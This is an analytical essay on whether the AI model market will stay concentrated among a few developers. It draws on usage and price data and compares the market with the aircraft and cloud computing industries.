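The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with half the market adds 2,500 and a firm with 2 per cent adds 4. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

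For consumer chatbots, the most widely repeated shares come from Similarweb, a company that estimates visits to websites. It posted them on LinkedIn on 11 June 2026, with data up to 26 May, and PPC Land (2026) published the exact figures for seven chatbots. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives matching figures, rounded. In the table, the shares of the four smaller chatbots (DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity) are squared separately and then added.

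| Chatbot | Share a year earlier (%) | Squared | Share in May 2026 (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.4 | 5,837 | 52.7 | 2,777 |
| Gemini | 8.9 | 79 | 27.3 | 745 |
| Claude | 1.6 | 3 | 8.9 | 79 |
| Four others | 11.8 | 43 | 10.1 | 30 |
| Index | | 5,962 | | 3,631 |

Counting only the top three firms, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration fell from about 5,900 to about 3,600 in one year, the equivalent of going from 1.7 equal-sized firms to 2.8. That is a large change, but the 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, and the later figure is equivalent to almost five equal-sized firms.

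The fall in chatbot concentration stopped soon afterwards. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's report on Similarweb data, gives ChatGPT 56.6 per cent of visits in October, Gemini 24.7 per cent and Claude 11.7 per cent. Momentic counts only visits to the seven chatbots, so its shares are slightly higher than those in the table and the two sets aren't directly comparable. In Momentic's series, the concentration index rose from about 3,840 in April to about 3,970 in October.

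The index doesn't measure which firm holds which share. If ChatGPT and Gemini swapped shares, the index would stay the same, but the claim that the same companies stay on top would look much weaker. Movement between firms can be measured simply by adding up the percentage points gained by every chatbot that grew. In Momentic's series, that total was about 20 points between October 2025 and April 2026, and only a little over 5 in the following six months. This slowdown is the best sign in the market data that shares may be settling. However, it covers only half a year, and Claude's visits rose by 24 per cent in October alone.

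ChatGPT lost share as Gemini and Claude grew, but its own traffic stayed between 5.35 billion and 6.17 billion visits a month from July 2025 to October 2026. Total visits don't show whether Gemini gained new users or people who had left ChatGPT, and the second would be stronger evidence that switching is easy.

Web visits also miss a lot of use, including phone apps, Meta's assistant inside its social networks, and Gemini within Google's other products. Momentic's figures also exclude large Chinese chatbots such as Doubao. App data from the research firm Apptopia, reported in Fortune (2026), show ChatGPT's share falling from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later, while Grok's rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. Grok had only 3.5 per cent of web visits at the time. Visits are an even worse guide to revenue. Claude had about a fifth as many as ChatGPT in October, although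 Anthropic had just reported much higher revenue than OpenAI.

### How often the leader changes

Leadership changed much faster among software developers than among chatbot users. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025. Google passed it and reached just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year. Then xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) took the lead after it released a cheap coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of all use, and none of them had existed in February.

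Much of this turnover was between models from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost little. The short stays on the OECD's frontier may also overstate turnover between companies, because a developer's new model may displace its old one. But the OECD reports that both incumbents and specialised labs move on and off the frontier, so at least some of the turnover is between companies.

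OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers switch models. The service is designed to make switching simple, its users are mostly young software firms, and programming accounts for about half of their use. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating shares on OpenRouter as shares of the world market. On Azure, which has more established customers, over half of firms used a single model in any given month. Even among firms that used several, most gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one. A developer can therefore lose nearly all of a customer's business if that customer switches.

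Usage is also more concentrated within individual kinds of work than overall. OpenRouter's concentration index is close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. Different developers lead in different fields, which fits Amodei's remark that models are good at different things. But the leaders in those fields also changed during 2025. Programmers mostly preferred Claude until xAI's coding model arrived.

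The forecast depends more on whether companies leave the top group than on whether they change places within it. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 per cent of enterprise use (not spending), OpenAI had 25 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the end of 2023, and Google had 20 per cent. The same three companies had the most chatbot traffic in October 2026. The claim that the same companies stay in the top group has held up reasonably well over this short period, but their ranking has not been stable.

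### Falling prices and the price of the best model

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The index adjusts for quality. For example, if the best model costs $10 this year and an equally good one costs $2 next year, the price of that quality has fallen by 80 per cent. But if a better model comes out next year at $10, a customer who always buys the best still pays $10.

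Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models rarely changed a price after launch. In a typical week, 1.8 per cent of closed models changed price, compared with 5.5 per cent of open ones. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost exactly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

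After allowing for measured quality and a few other features, open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones, but most customers still chose closed ones. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the quality tests may miss real differences, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation. These prices don't look like those of a commodity, although Brookings calls the leading developers "oligopolists producing commodity products".

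Even firms that run identical open models compete less on price than Bertrand's model predicts. In that model the cheapest host would take all the demand, but a host whose price was 1 per cent lower attracted only about 1.1 per cent more use. That estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, so customers may respond more strongly over a year.

Outsiders can't work out margins from prices alone, because they can't see what it costs to run a closed model. Customers' bills can also rise while prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, according to the OECD. The evidence is therefore compatible with the surviving developers earning more than their costs, but does not establish that they do.

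In December 2025, about 90 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring roughly 0.6 or less on a quality index, although the best available scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators the least capable. The leading developers also compete for cheaper work. In October 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 cents per million input tokens, a tenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Momentic.

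Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for margins that last a long time. Peterson calculated the revenue that would justify valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. In the main calculation, Peterson assumes that investors require a return of 15 per cent a year and that each company eventually keeps 25 per cent of its revenue as cash after all costs, including training. On those assumptions, OpenAI would need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion in ten years, and Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion. If investors accept a 10 per cent return and the companies keep 40 per cent of revenue, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

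About three-quarters of the value in the main calculation comes from cash the companies would earn after the tenth year. If those later earnings were worth only half as much, for example because rivals had caught up, the revenue needed in year ten would rise by more than 60 per cent. The valuations therefore depend heavily on a stable oligopoly, or on something even better for these two companies. The calculation shows what investors would need to believe, but it is not evidence that either outcome will happen.

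### The return of Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta and SpaceXAI both fell behind and came back, so their cases show what catching up requires. Menlo estimated that Meta's open-weight Llama models had 9 per cent of enterprise use in mid-2025, but by early 2026 Brookings no longer considered Meta a significant player. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already begun an expensive recovery. *The Warring States Period* reports that Meta offered researchers pay comparable to star athletes' and made a deal to bring in people from the data company Scale AI. It also assigned its own employees to produce training data, and morale suffered.

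Meta's spending produced Muse Spark 1.1 in mid-2026. The model was not among the best but was competitive at its price, which was even lower than that of comparable Chinese models. A start-up that had spent as much could hardly have charged so little, but Meta could draw on its advertising profits.

SpaceXAI used Claude through the coding tool Cursor to speed up its own work until Anthropic blocked its access in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict how their models can be used to build competing ones, which is a barrier to entry unrelated to capital. SpaceX got around this barrier by buying Cursor and using its data to train Grok 4.5.

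Earlier versions of Grok were no longer competitive, which left SpaceX with spare computing capacity to rent to Anthropic and Google. *The Warring States Period* suggests that the rent can pay for more attempts to catch up. If so, two of the leading developers are helping to finance a competitor, presumably because they think the capacity is worth it.

Despite better models, neither Grok nor Meta AI has yet gained a large share of the market. Grok's web visits fell by 3 per cent between July and October 2026, leaving it with 1.9 per cent of the seven chatbots' total. Meta AI's share is harder to judge because the web figures exclude it. However, Similarweb found that Meta AI and Claude had the fastest-growing apps in the United States in the year to May.

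These two cases weaken the claim that entry is rare, but only for companies that can spare billions of dollars and are willing to lose them. Apple also had the money, but it chose to use Google's models instead of building its own.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers entered the market by giving their models away. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and in February its website drew 12.1 per cent of visits to the seven chatbots. That share fell to 4.2 per cent by October 2025 and was 3.5 per cent a year later. Menlo put DeepSeek at 1 per cent of enterprise use in mid-2025.

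Software developers were more interested in open models. DeepSeek reached 20 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, and the share of all open models rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August. By December it was back to 25 per cent, mainly because xAI's closed coding model had become popular. An open model can gain customers very quickly, but little stops them from switching to another model.

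Americans can use these models without sending data to China, because any company with enough chips can run a downloaded model and sell access to it. By late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter had at least ten hosts each. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing for training. If open models account for a quarter of the tokens and cost a tenth as much as closed ones, they receive only about 3 per cent of the spending, and much of that goes to the hosts.

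American adoption of Chinese open models in 2026 was strongest among small firms. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking money from the firm was using one. This is one investor's impression. Brookings, which quotes it, adds that programmers at large companies made little use of such models. Ramp's economist nevertheless saw the growing use of cheaper models as a threat to the leading developers, whose plans depend on businesses spending ever more on the best models. So far, cheap models have limited what anyone can charge for average work, but they have not stopped Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI by selling expensive models to businesses.

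Giving models away has not deterred investors either. *The Warring States Period* lists $4 billion for Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), over $7 billion for DeepSeek and $2 billion for Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Zhipu and Moonshot have no rich parent company, so they are better evidence than Meta or SpaceX against the claim that entry is rare. DeepSeek is weaker evidence because the hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed it. However, all three entered behind the leaders, and their main attraction was a low price.

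According to the essay, Chinese developers will probably close their models or start charging the companies that host them, because they earn too little from free ones. Western companies would then have to trust a Chinese supplier with their data, and many would probably prefer an American model. Charging might give the Chinese developers enough money to compete with the leading developers, but it would remove the free alternative that now keeps prices down for everyone else.

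## Comparison with commercial aircraft manufacturing

Market data on AI cover only about three years, too short a period to show whether a small group of leaders can last. The record for large passenger jets is much longer. Boeing and Airbus have held almost the whole market since 1997. Entering it costs billions of dollars and requires experience that few companies have.

### From four makers to two

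In the 1970s four companies made wide-bodied (two-aisle) jets: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus. The journalist John Newhouse called his 1982 book on the business *The Sporty Game*, because a maker might stake more than its net worth on a single model. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) puts development costs in 1994 dollars at $2.5 billion for Lockheed's L-1011, $3.6 billion for Boeing's 747 and $4.7 billion for its 777. Forecasts for the Airbus A380 were about $10 billion.

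Lockheed lost money on the L-1011 and then stopped making airliners. The L-1011 competed directly with McDonnell Douglas's very similar DC-10, and in 1971 Lockheed needed a federal guarantee for $250 million of loans to stay in business. Benkard found that the L-1011 sold for less than its average production cost for essentially all of its 14 years in production. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on production, in addition to the development cost. Including development, it lost about $20 million on each of the 250 aircraft, which typically sold for around $60 million.

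McDonnell Douglas outlasted Lockheed but did not keep up with its rivals' new models, and Boeing bought it in 1997. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger because it believed McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor for airline orders. Air travel had grown enormously since the 1970s, yet the number of makers had halved. Development costs had also risen, so the theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict this outcome.

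But governments also influenced how many manufacturers survived. European governments backed several failures before Airbus, founded in 1970, succeeded. They lent it money for new models, which it repaid out of sales. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003. Boeing benefited from federal research money and state tax breaks. In 2004 the United States and the European Union each complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled that both had given illegal subsidies. In 2019 it authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 it authorised European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. Both sides agreed in 2021 to suspend the tariffs for five years. Without European public money, there might well have been only one large manufacturer, although McDonnell Douglas would also have faced less competition without Airbus.

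### Why experience deters entry

A learning curve describes how unit costs fall as a maker gains experience. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright observed that an aircraft needed about 20 per cent less labour each time the total number built doubled. The usual formula is

L = A × E^θ,

where L is the labour needed for one aircraft, E is the maker's experience, A is a constant and θ is a negative number. Each doubling of experience multiplies the labour by 2^θ.

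Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used Lockheed's labour records for every L-1011. Over the first 112 aircraft, the labour needed for each one fell by 30 per cent with every doubling of cumulative output. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per aircraft then began to rise again, even though cumulative output was still growing.

Benkard's explanation is that a company forgets. Workers leave or change jobs, and those who stay get out of practice at tasks they seldom repeat. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, so it kept losing experience in slumps and having to train people again. A new version with a shorter fuselage set it back further, because only about 70 per cent of the production tasks carried over. In Benkard's estimates, 61 per cent of a company's experience survives from one year to the next:

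next year's E = 0.61 × this year's E + this year's output.

With steady output, experience therefore stops growing once it equals about 2.6 years of production. A company building 40 aircraft a year levels off at 103 aircraft of experience, and one building 10 levels off at 26. Benkard estimates θ at −0.63 when forgetting is included, so the smaller company needs 2.4 times as much labour per aircraft, however long it has been in business. A newcomer building 40 a year from the start would need only about 18 per cent more labour per aircraft than its established rival after three years. Its difficulty is finding buyers for 40 aircraft a year while its costs are still high.

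In Benkard's 2004 model, a newcomer with three equal rivals initially prices a small wide-body at 33 to 79 per cent of its production cost, depending mainly on how far the rivals' own costs have fallen. The model predicts 49 per cent for the first year of Lockheed's L-1011, and the actual figure was 48. Forty per cent of aircraft never earn back their costs, and the rest usually take 10 to 15 years to do so. Lockheed's persistence was reasonable in this model, because it always had some chance of future profits and each aircraft it built made the next one cheaper to produce.

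The model does not explain why two companies remain. Benkard allowed at most four firms, each making one type of aircraft, to keep the computation manageable. The average number of firms was 3.8, so the market was nearly always at that limit. The model is more useful for judging competition policy. A rule against any firm having more than 51 per cent of sales reduced total welfare in 93 per cent of simulations, though by less than 1 per cent on average. Welfare fell because the rule kept the most efficient maker from producing more. A monopoly with no threat of entry led to far lower welfare than the competitive market did, with or without the rule.

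### The C Series and the C919

In 2008 Bombardier, a Canadian maker of smaller jets, launched the C Series, a jet for roughly 100 to 150 passengers with new engines that used much less fuel. Airbus responded in 2010 by offering new engines on its A320, and Boeing reportedly gave airlines steep discounts to keep Bombardier out. The C Series went about $2 billion over budget, and in 2015 the government of Quebec put in $1 billion to keep it going.

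Delta Air Lines ordered 75 of the aircraft in 2016. Boeing then filed a trade complaint, and the US Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300 per cent. In October 2017 Bombardier agreed to give Airbus a majority stake in the programme for no cash. A US trade tribunal rejected the duties three months later, but Bombardier had already agreed to give up control. Airbus still sells the aircraft as the A220. Bombardier had a competitive product and a major customer but could not afford to wait for the profits.

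COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, can wait longer. It delivered its first C919, a competitor to the A320 and the Boeing 737, in December 2022. By the end of September 2026 it had delivered 43, all but one of them to China's three largest airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Each made 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for an A320, so the airlines that have the C919 do use it. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and its figures come from an industry data company.)

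That is an average of about 11 deliveries a year, close to the slower company in the learning example. Airbus delivers about 50 A320-family jets in an average month. COMAC's deliveries across all models fell by 35 per cent in 2026, as trade tensions with the United States restricted its access to Western engines and electronics, according to *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* by CAPA, an aviation research firm. CAPA thinks that Chinese airlines could keep the factory busy even if COMAC sells little abroad. The head of Europe's aviation regulator said in 2025 that European approval of the C919 would take another three to six years.

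Airbus and COMAC entered commercial aircraft manufacturing with the backing of governments that would pay for decades of losses, so neither is much of a precedent for a start-up that depends on private investors.

### How two makers raced

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in response to Airbus, its only large rival. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Airbus announced the A320neo in December 2010, with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on the 737, and that it would be better to build a completely new aircraft towards the end of the decade. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than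 a decade, called to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By the end of August, Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst had estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Boeing worried about losing a customer even though it had only one large rival. But the two companies raced to deliver improved versions of old aircraft, and Boeing dropped the more ambitious project. A race between a few firms can therefore speed up product launches while delaying larger advances.

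The new engines were bigger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command, based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

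After an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff found that pressure over costs and deadlines had undermined safety. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics. It also rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra check on airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because pilots might then have needed simulator training. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing presented MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later got the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

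The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. The committee found four cases in which such employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one case, the employee had agreed with the plan to play down MCAS.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the committee relied too much on the general press, including for its finding that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure. The account of the telephone call comes from the *New York Times*, but the evidence about the clock, the testing hours and the 2013 meeting comes from Boeing's managers and documents. The objection therefore barely weakens the findings about what Boeing did.

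*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash.

Even the prospect of a huge loss did not make Boeing careful enough to prevent the MAX crashes, which had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020. Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the crashes cost it the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft.

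### Accident rates under certification

Flying nevertheless became far safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. The risk roughly halved every decade, both when there were several large manufacturers and after only two remained, so there is little reason to credit the duopoly for the improvement.

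Improvements in jet safety don't prove that certification was responsible. American law has required certification since the 1920s, so there is no period of jet travel without it to compare. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved.

The earlier race to sell wide-body jets is a better comparison. McDonnell Douglas rushed the DC-10 to match Lockheed while Boeing was also selling wide-bodies. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight. The FAA accepted the company's promise to fix the fault instead of ordering a fix. Two years later the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and 346 people died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined.

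A race among three makers and a race between two both ended in disaster, and in both cases the regulator had trusted the manufacturer. Two disasters do not establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that having fewer AI developers would by itself stop them from racing or make their products safe. They also show that a regulator is not enough if it depends on the company to understand the product.

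### Where AI differs

| | Large aircraft | Frontier AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the bet | One model can ruin its maker | One training run is affordable, but years of computing contracts may not be | Partly |
| Product life | Decades | Months | No |
| Switching supplier | Slow, with crews to retrain | Quick for many software developers, slower for large firms | Partly |
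| Learning by doing | Lowers the cost of each aircraft | Mainly improves the next model | Weakly |
| State support | Decisive for Airbus and COMAC | Less important than private money so far | Partly |
| Copying the leader | Very difficult | Possible within months | No |
| Approval before sale | Compulsory | Not generally required in the United States | No |

Whether the same companies stay depends most on how long their products last. The median aircraft in Benkard's long simulations stayed in production for 22 years, so a bad choice could hurt its maker for a decade or more. A leading AI model usually loses its place within months. A developer can therefore recover from a bad model with the next one, as Meta did, but a good model protects it only briefly. This makes the ranking of leading AI companies less stable than that of aircraft makers, even if the number of companies is similar.

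Anthropic also differs from Lockheed in betting much less on any one model than on demand for AI over several years. A training run of $1.5 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's last private valuation, while its non-cancellable contracts equal about 46 per cent of that valuation. Lockheed could have failed in a booming market because airlines preferred the DC-10, but Anthropic's contracts would be most dangerous if demand across the whole market fell short of expectations.

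Switching manufacturers is harder for airlines than the L-1011's history suggests. Benkard assumed that switching costs were small because 10 to 20 per cent of the wide-body fleet changes operator each year. But Boeing worked hard to spare airlines simulator training on the MAX, which makes sense only if retraining pilots influences what airlines buy. Many AI customers can change models by editing a line of code. The established companies on Microsoft's Azure that rely on a single model are more like airlines.

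Nobody appears to have estimated a learning curve for frontier AI like Benkard's for the L-1011. Experience probably takes a different form in AI, where fewer people hold the know-how and it moves easily when researchers change employers. Building 40 L-1011s a year at 226,000 hours each would have required about 4,500 workers, not counting those who made the wings and other large parts that Lockheed bought from suppliers. A rival could not hire that workforce away. Mistral, by contrast, raised its first funding on the experience of about a dozen people.

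A follower in AI can also learn from the leader's product, as Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of doing with Claude. COMAC can inspect an A320 but still has to buy engines for its own jets from the West. The closest parallel to those engines in AI is advanced chips, whose supply the US government also restricts. On this point, the comparison supports a forecast of few firms only if chips stay scarce or the leaders learn to prevent copying.

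Requiring certification for frontier AI models would make the AI industry more like aircraft manufacturing. Certification has probably made flying safer, but it has also kept the C919 out of Europe, where Airbus and Boeing still sell their planes. A government that required similar approval for AI models would have to accept some protection of established developers, which could most easily pay for the tests and withstand the delay.

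## Comparison with cloud computing

In his interview with Patel, Amodei himself compared the AI industry to cloud computing, which he said has "three, maybe four" players. Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and ready-made services such as databases. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done so since 2006, so the market is about twenty years old.

### Market shares since 2015

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates each company's share of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. The table combines these estimates from Mission Critical's *AWS Remains Dominant Despite Microsoft And Google Growth Surges*, Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The 2025 shares don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.

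| | 2015 | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31 | 29 | 26 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 20 | 19 |
| Google | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| All three | 44 | 63 | 61 |

Amazon has led throughout, but the company in third place has changed. In 2015 IBM was third with 7 per cent of the market. That November, Fortune (2015) reported a forecast by the research firm Forrester that many cloud providers would retreat or leave while Amazon, IBM and Microsoft gained share. Forrester was right that three companies would pull ahead, but IBM now has about 1 per cent. Google took its place after years of losses, including $5.6 billion in 2020, which its advertising business could easily cover. A similar forecast about AI could correctly predict the number of leading firms but misidentify one of them.

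"Three, maybe four" also leaves out many companies, which together hold 39 per cent of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for Haranas's figures is about 1,360, compared with about 3,600 for chatbot visits in May 2026. National and regional markets can be more concentrated. In the UK and the European Economic Area, AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of basic computing and storage in 2024, and those two shares alone put the index at 1,800 or more.

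### Profits

The leading cloud providers are very profitable. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating income on $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its margin rose to 39 per cent from about 35 per cent a year earlier, while Google Cloud's rose to 36 per cent from 24. Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit.

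Operating margins can overstate the profitability of a business that needs a lot of capital, so comparing profits with the money invested is more informative. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), made this comparison in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). It concluded that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which is the return investors require for the risk. In the Cournot example, three firms just covered their costs. The cloud leaders have done much better, so something besides the cost of building data centres is probably keeping competitors out.

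Cloud providers' profits in 2026 may be less secure than those the CMA examined, because they come partly from AI developers that are losing money.

### Why cloud customers stay

Fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the CMA. Large customers often use more than one cloud but spend most of their money with one provider.

Egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, are one reason it is hard to switch providers. At a hypothetical rate of 5 cents per gigabyte, a company that stores two million gigabytes would pay $100,000 to move its data elsewhere. The fees burden small customers most, along with those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. They also give cloud companies less reason to compete for their rivals' customers.

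A customer that pays the fee still has to adapt its software. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a program written for one company's database may need rewriting for another's. Engineers who know AWS well have to learn Azure. Some customers would like to split an application between two clouds, but data takes time to travel between them.

Microsoft has another advantage because many businesses depend on its software, including Windows Server and the database program SQL Server. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more for some of this software than some customers pay to use it on Azure. That makes the same work more expensive on a rival's cloud.

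The CMA objected to only some of the practices that tie customers to a provider. Many customers promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount, but the CMA found that these agreements did not harm competition in their current form because rivals could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits cloud companies give to new customers, though it thought larger credits could become a problem.

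New firms also face the costs that Amodei emphasised. Spending on data centres, networks and servers is largely sunk, and the biggest companies have lower average costs. Customers prefer a provider with a wide range of services, so a newcomer has to build many products before most businesses will consider it.

TVBEurope reported that AWS disputed the decision and said the CMA had disregarded evidence of robust competition. The CMA did find that some prices had fallen and that customers valued the quality and innovation of the services. It had no direct measure of how much customers were overpaying, but calculated as an illustration that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

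The CMA's findings undermine Amodei's argument that AI models should be at least as able as clouds to earn a profit because they differ more from one another than clouds do. Clouds do similar jobs but are incompatible in their details, which is a large part of what protects their profits. AI models differ in what they do well, but customers can switch between them fairly easily.

Even when customers rarely switch, though, market shares can change if the market grows quickly. Worldwide cloud spending rose from $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $168 billion a year later. By Synergy's market share figures, Amazon and Google each took about a fifth of the increase. That was less than Amazon's existing share and more than Google's, so Google could catch up without taking any customers from Amazon. AI spending has been growing even faster, so an early lead among AI customers would offer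 similarly little protection, even if none of them ever switched.

### What regulators have changed

In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary changes from AWS and Microsoft instead of opening a formal investigation of their clouds. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who leave, and to lower them for customers who move data between clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

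*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had dropped the fees for leaving and begun connecting their clouds to others, starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

Microsoft made no material progress on the licensing problem, so in May the CMA opened a formal investigation of its business software. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on the company. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

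The European Union has gone further on fees. Its Data Act bans technical and contractual obstacles to switching cloud providers and, from January 2027, abolishes switching charges, Tech Policy Press reports. How much easier switching becomes will depend on how far the ban reduces those obstacles. If the company in the example above faced a $100,000 egress fee and $2 million of work on its software, abolishing the fee would cut the cost of leaving by less than 5 per cent.

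AI may do more than the fee rules to help customers switch clouds. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work involved, "at least to a degree". If agents can cheaply rewrite a company's systems for another provider, the cloud market will lose some of the stability that made it an attractive comparison for the AI market.

### How Oracle and CoreWeave got in

The CMA expected the strong positions of AWS and Microsoft to last, but new cloud companies have grown quickly by serving AI developers. Oracle's share of the world market rose from 3 to 4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its cloud revenue grew by 62 per cent. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI suggests that AI accounts for much of this growth.

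CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion of quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 2 per cent of the world market. SpaceX had 3 per cent and Anthropic had 2 per cent, and both appeared in Synergy's top ten for the first time.

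These companies avoided the barriers that the CMA described. A developer training a model needs a great many chips in one place, but it can do without most of a large cloud's other services, and without a provider that already holds its customer records or runs its payroll. A few big buyers account for most of the demand, so a specialist can fill its data centres with one or two contracts and borrow against them without first winning thousands of ordinary businesses.

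The chip shortage gave the specialists an opening, because the large clouds could not build fast enough to meet demand and some rented capacity from the newcomers. In 2024 Microsoft alone provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reported that revenue from renting out AI chips was growing by more than 200 per cent a year by late 2025.

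But the newcomers have done little to increase competition in ordinary cloud computing. The CMA found that renting AI chips is not a substitute for it, so a bank that dislikes Amazon's database prices gains little from CoreWeave's arrival. Synergy's figures combine the two businesses, which makes the original oligopoly look more open than it is. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, also told Haranas that many newcomers would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that the market would consolidate. If chips become plentiful, the large clouds will no longer need to rent from smaller ones.

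A start-up could enter AI in much the same way, by serving a new kind of demand before established firms have secured the buyers. Cheap coding models did this in 2025, but their users soon moved on.

### Replacing an AI model

An application that uses an AI model usually sends text and the model's name to the developer's computers and receives text back. A programmer can often change models by replacing the name and address in a few lines of code. The company then needs to test the new model, because instructions that worked well with the old one may work less well. But it has no database to move, and it may be able to send a tenth of its requests to the new model first and compare the results.

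AI customers also have more reason to switch providers than cloud customers do, because the best model changes every few months. A cloud rarely becomes so much better than its rivals that moving to it would be worth a year of engineering work.

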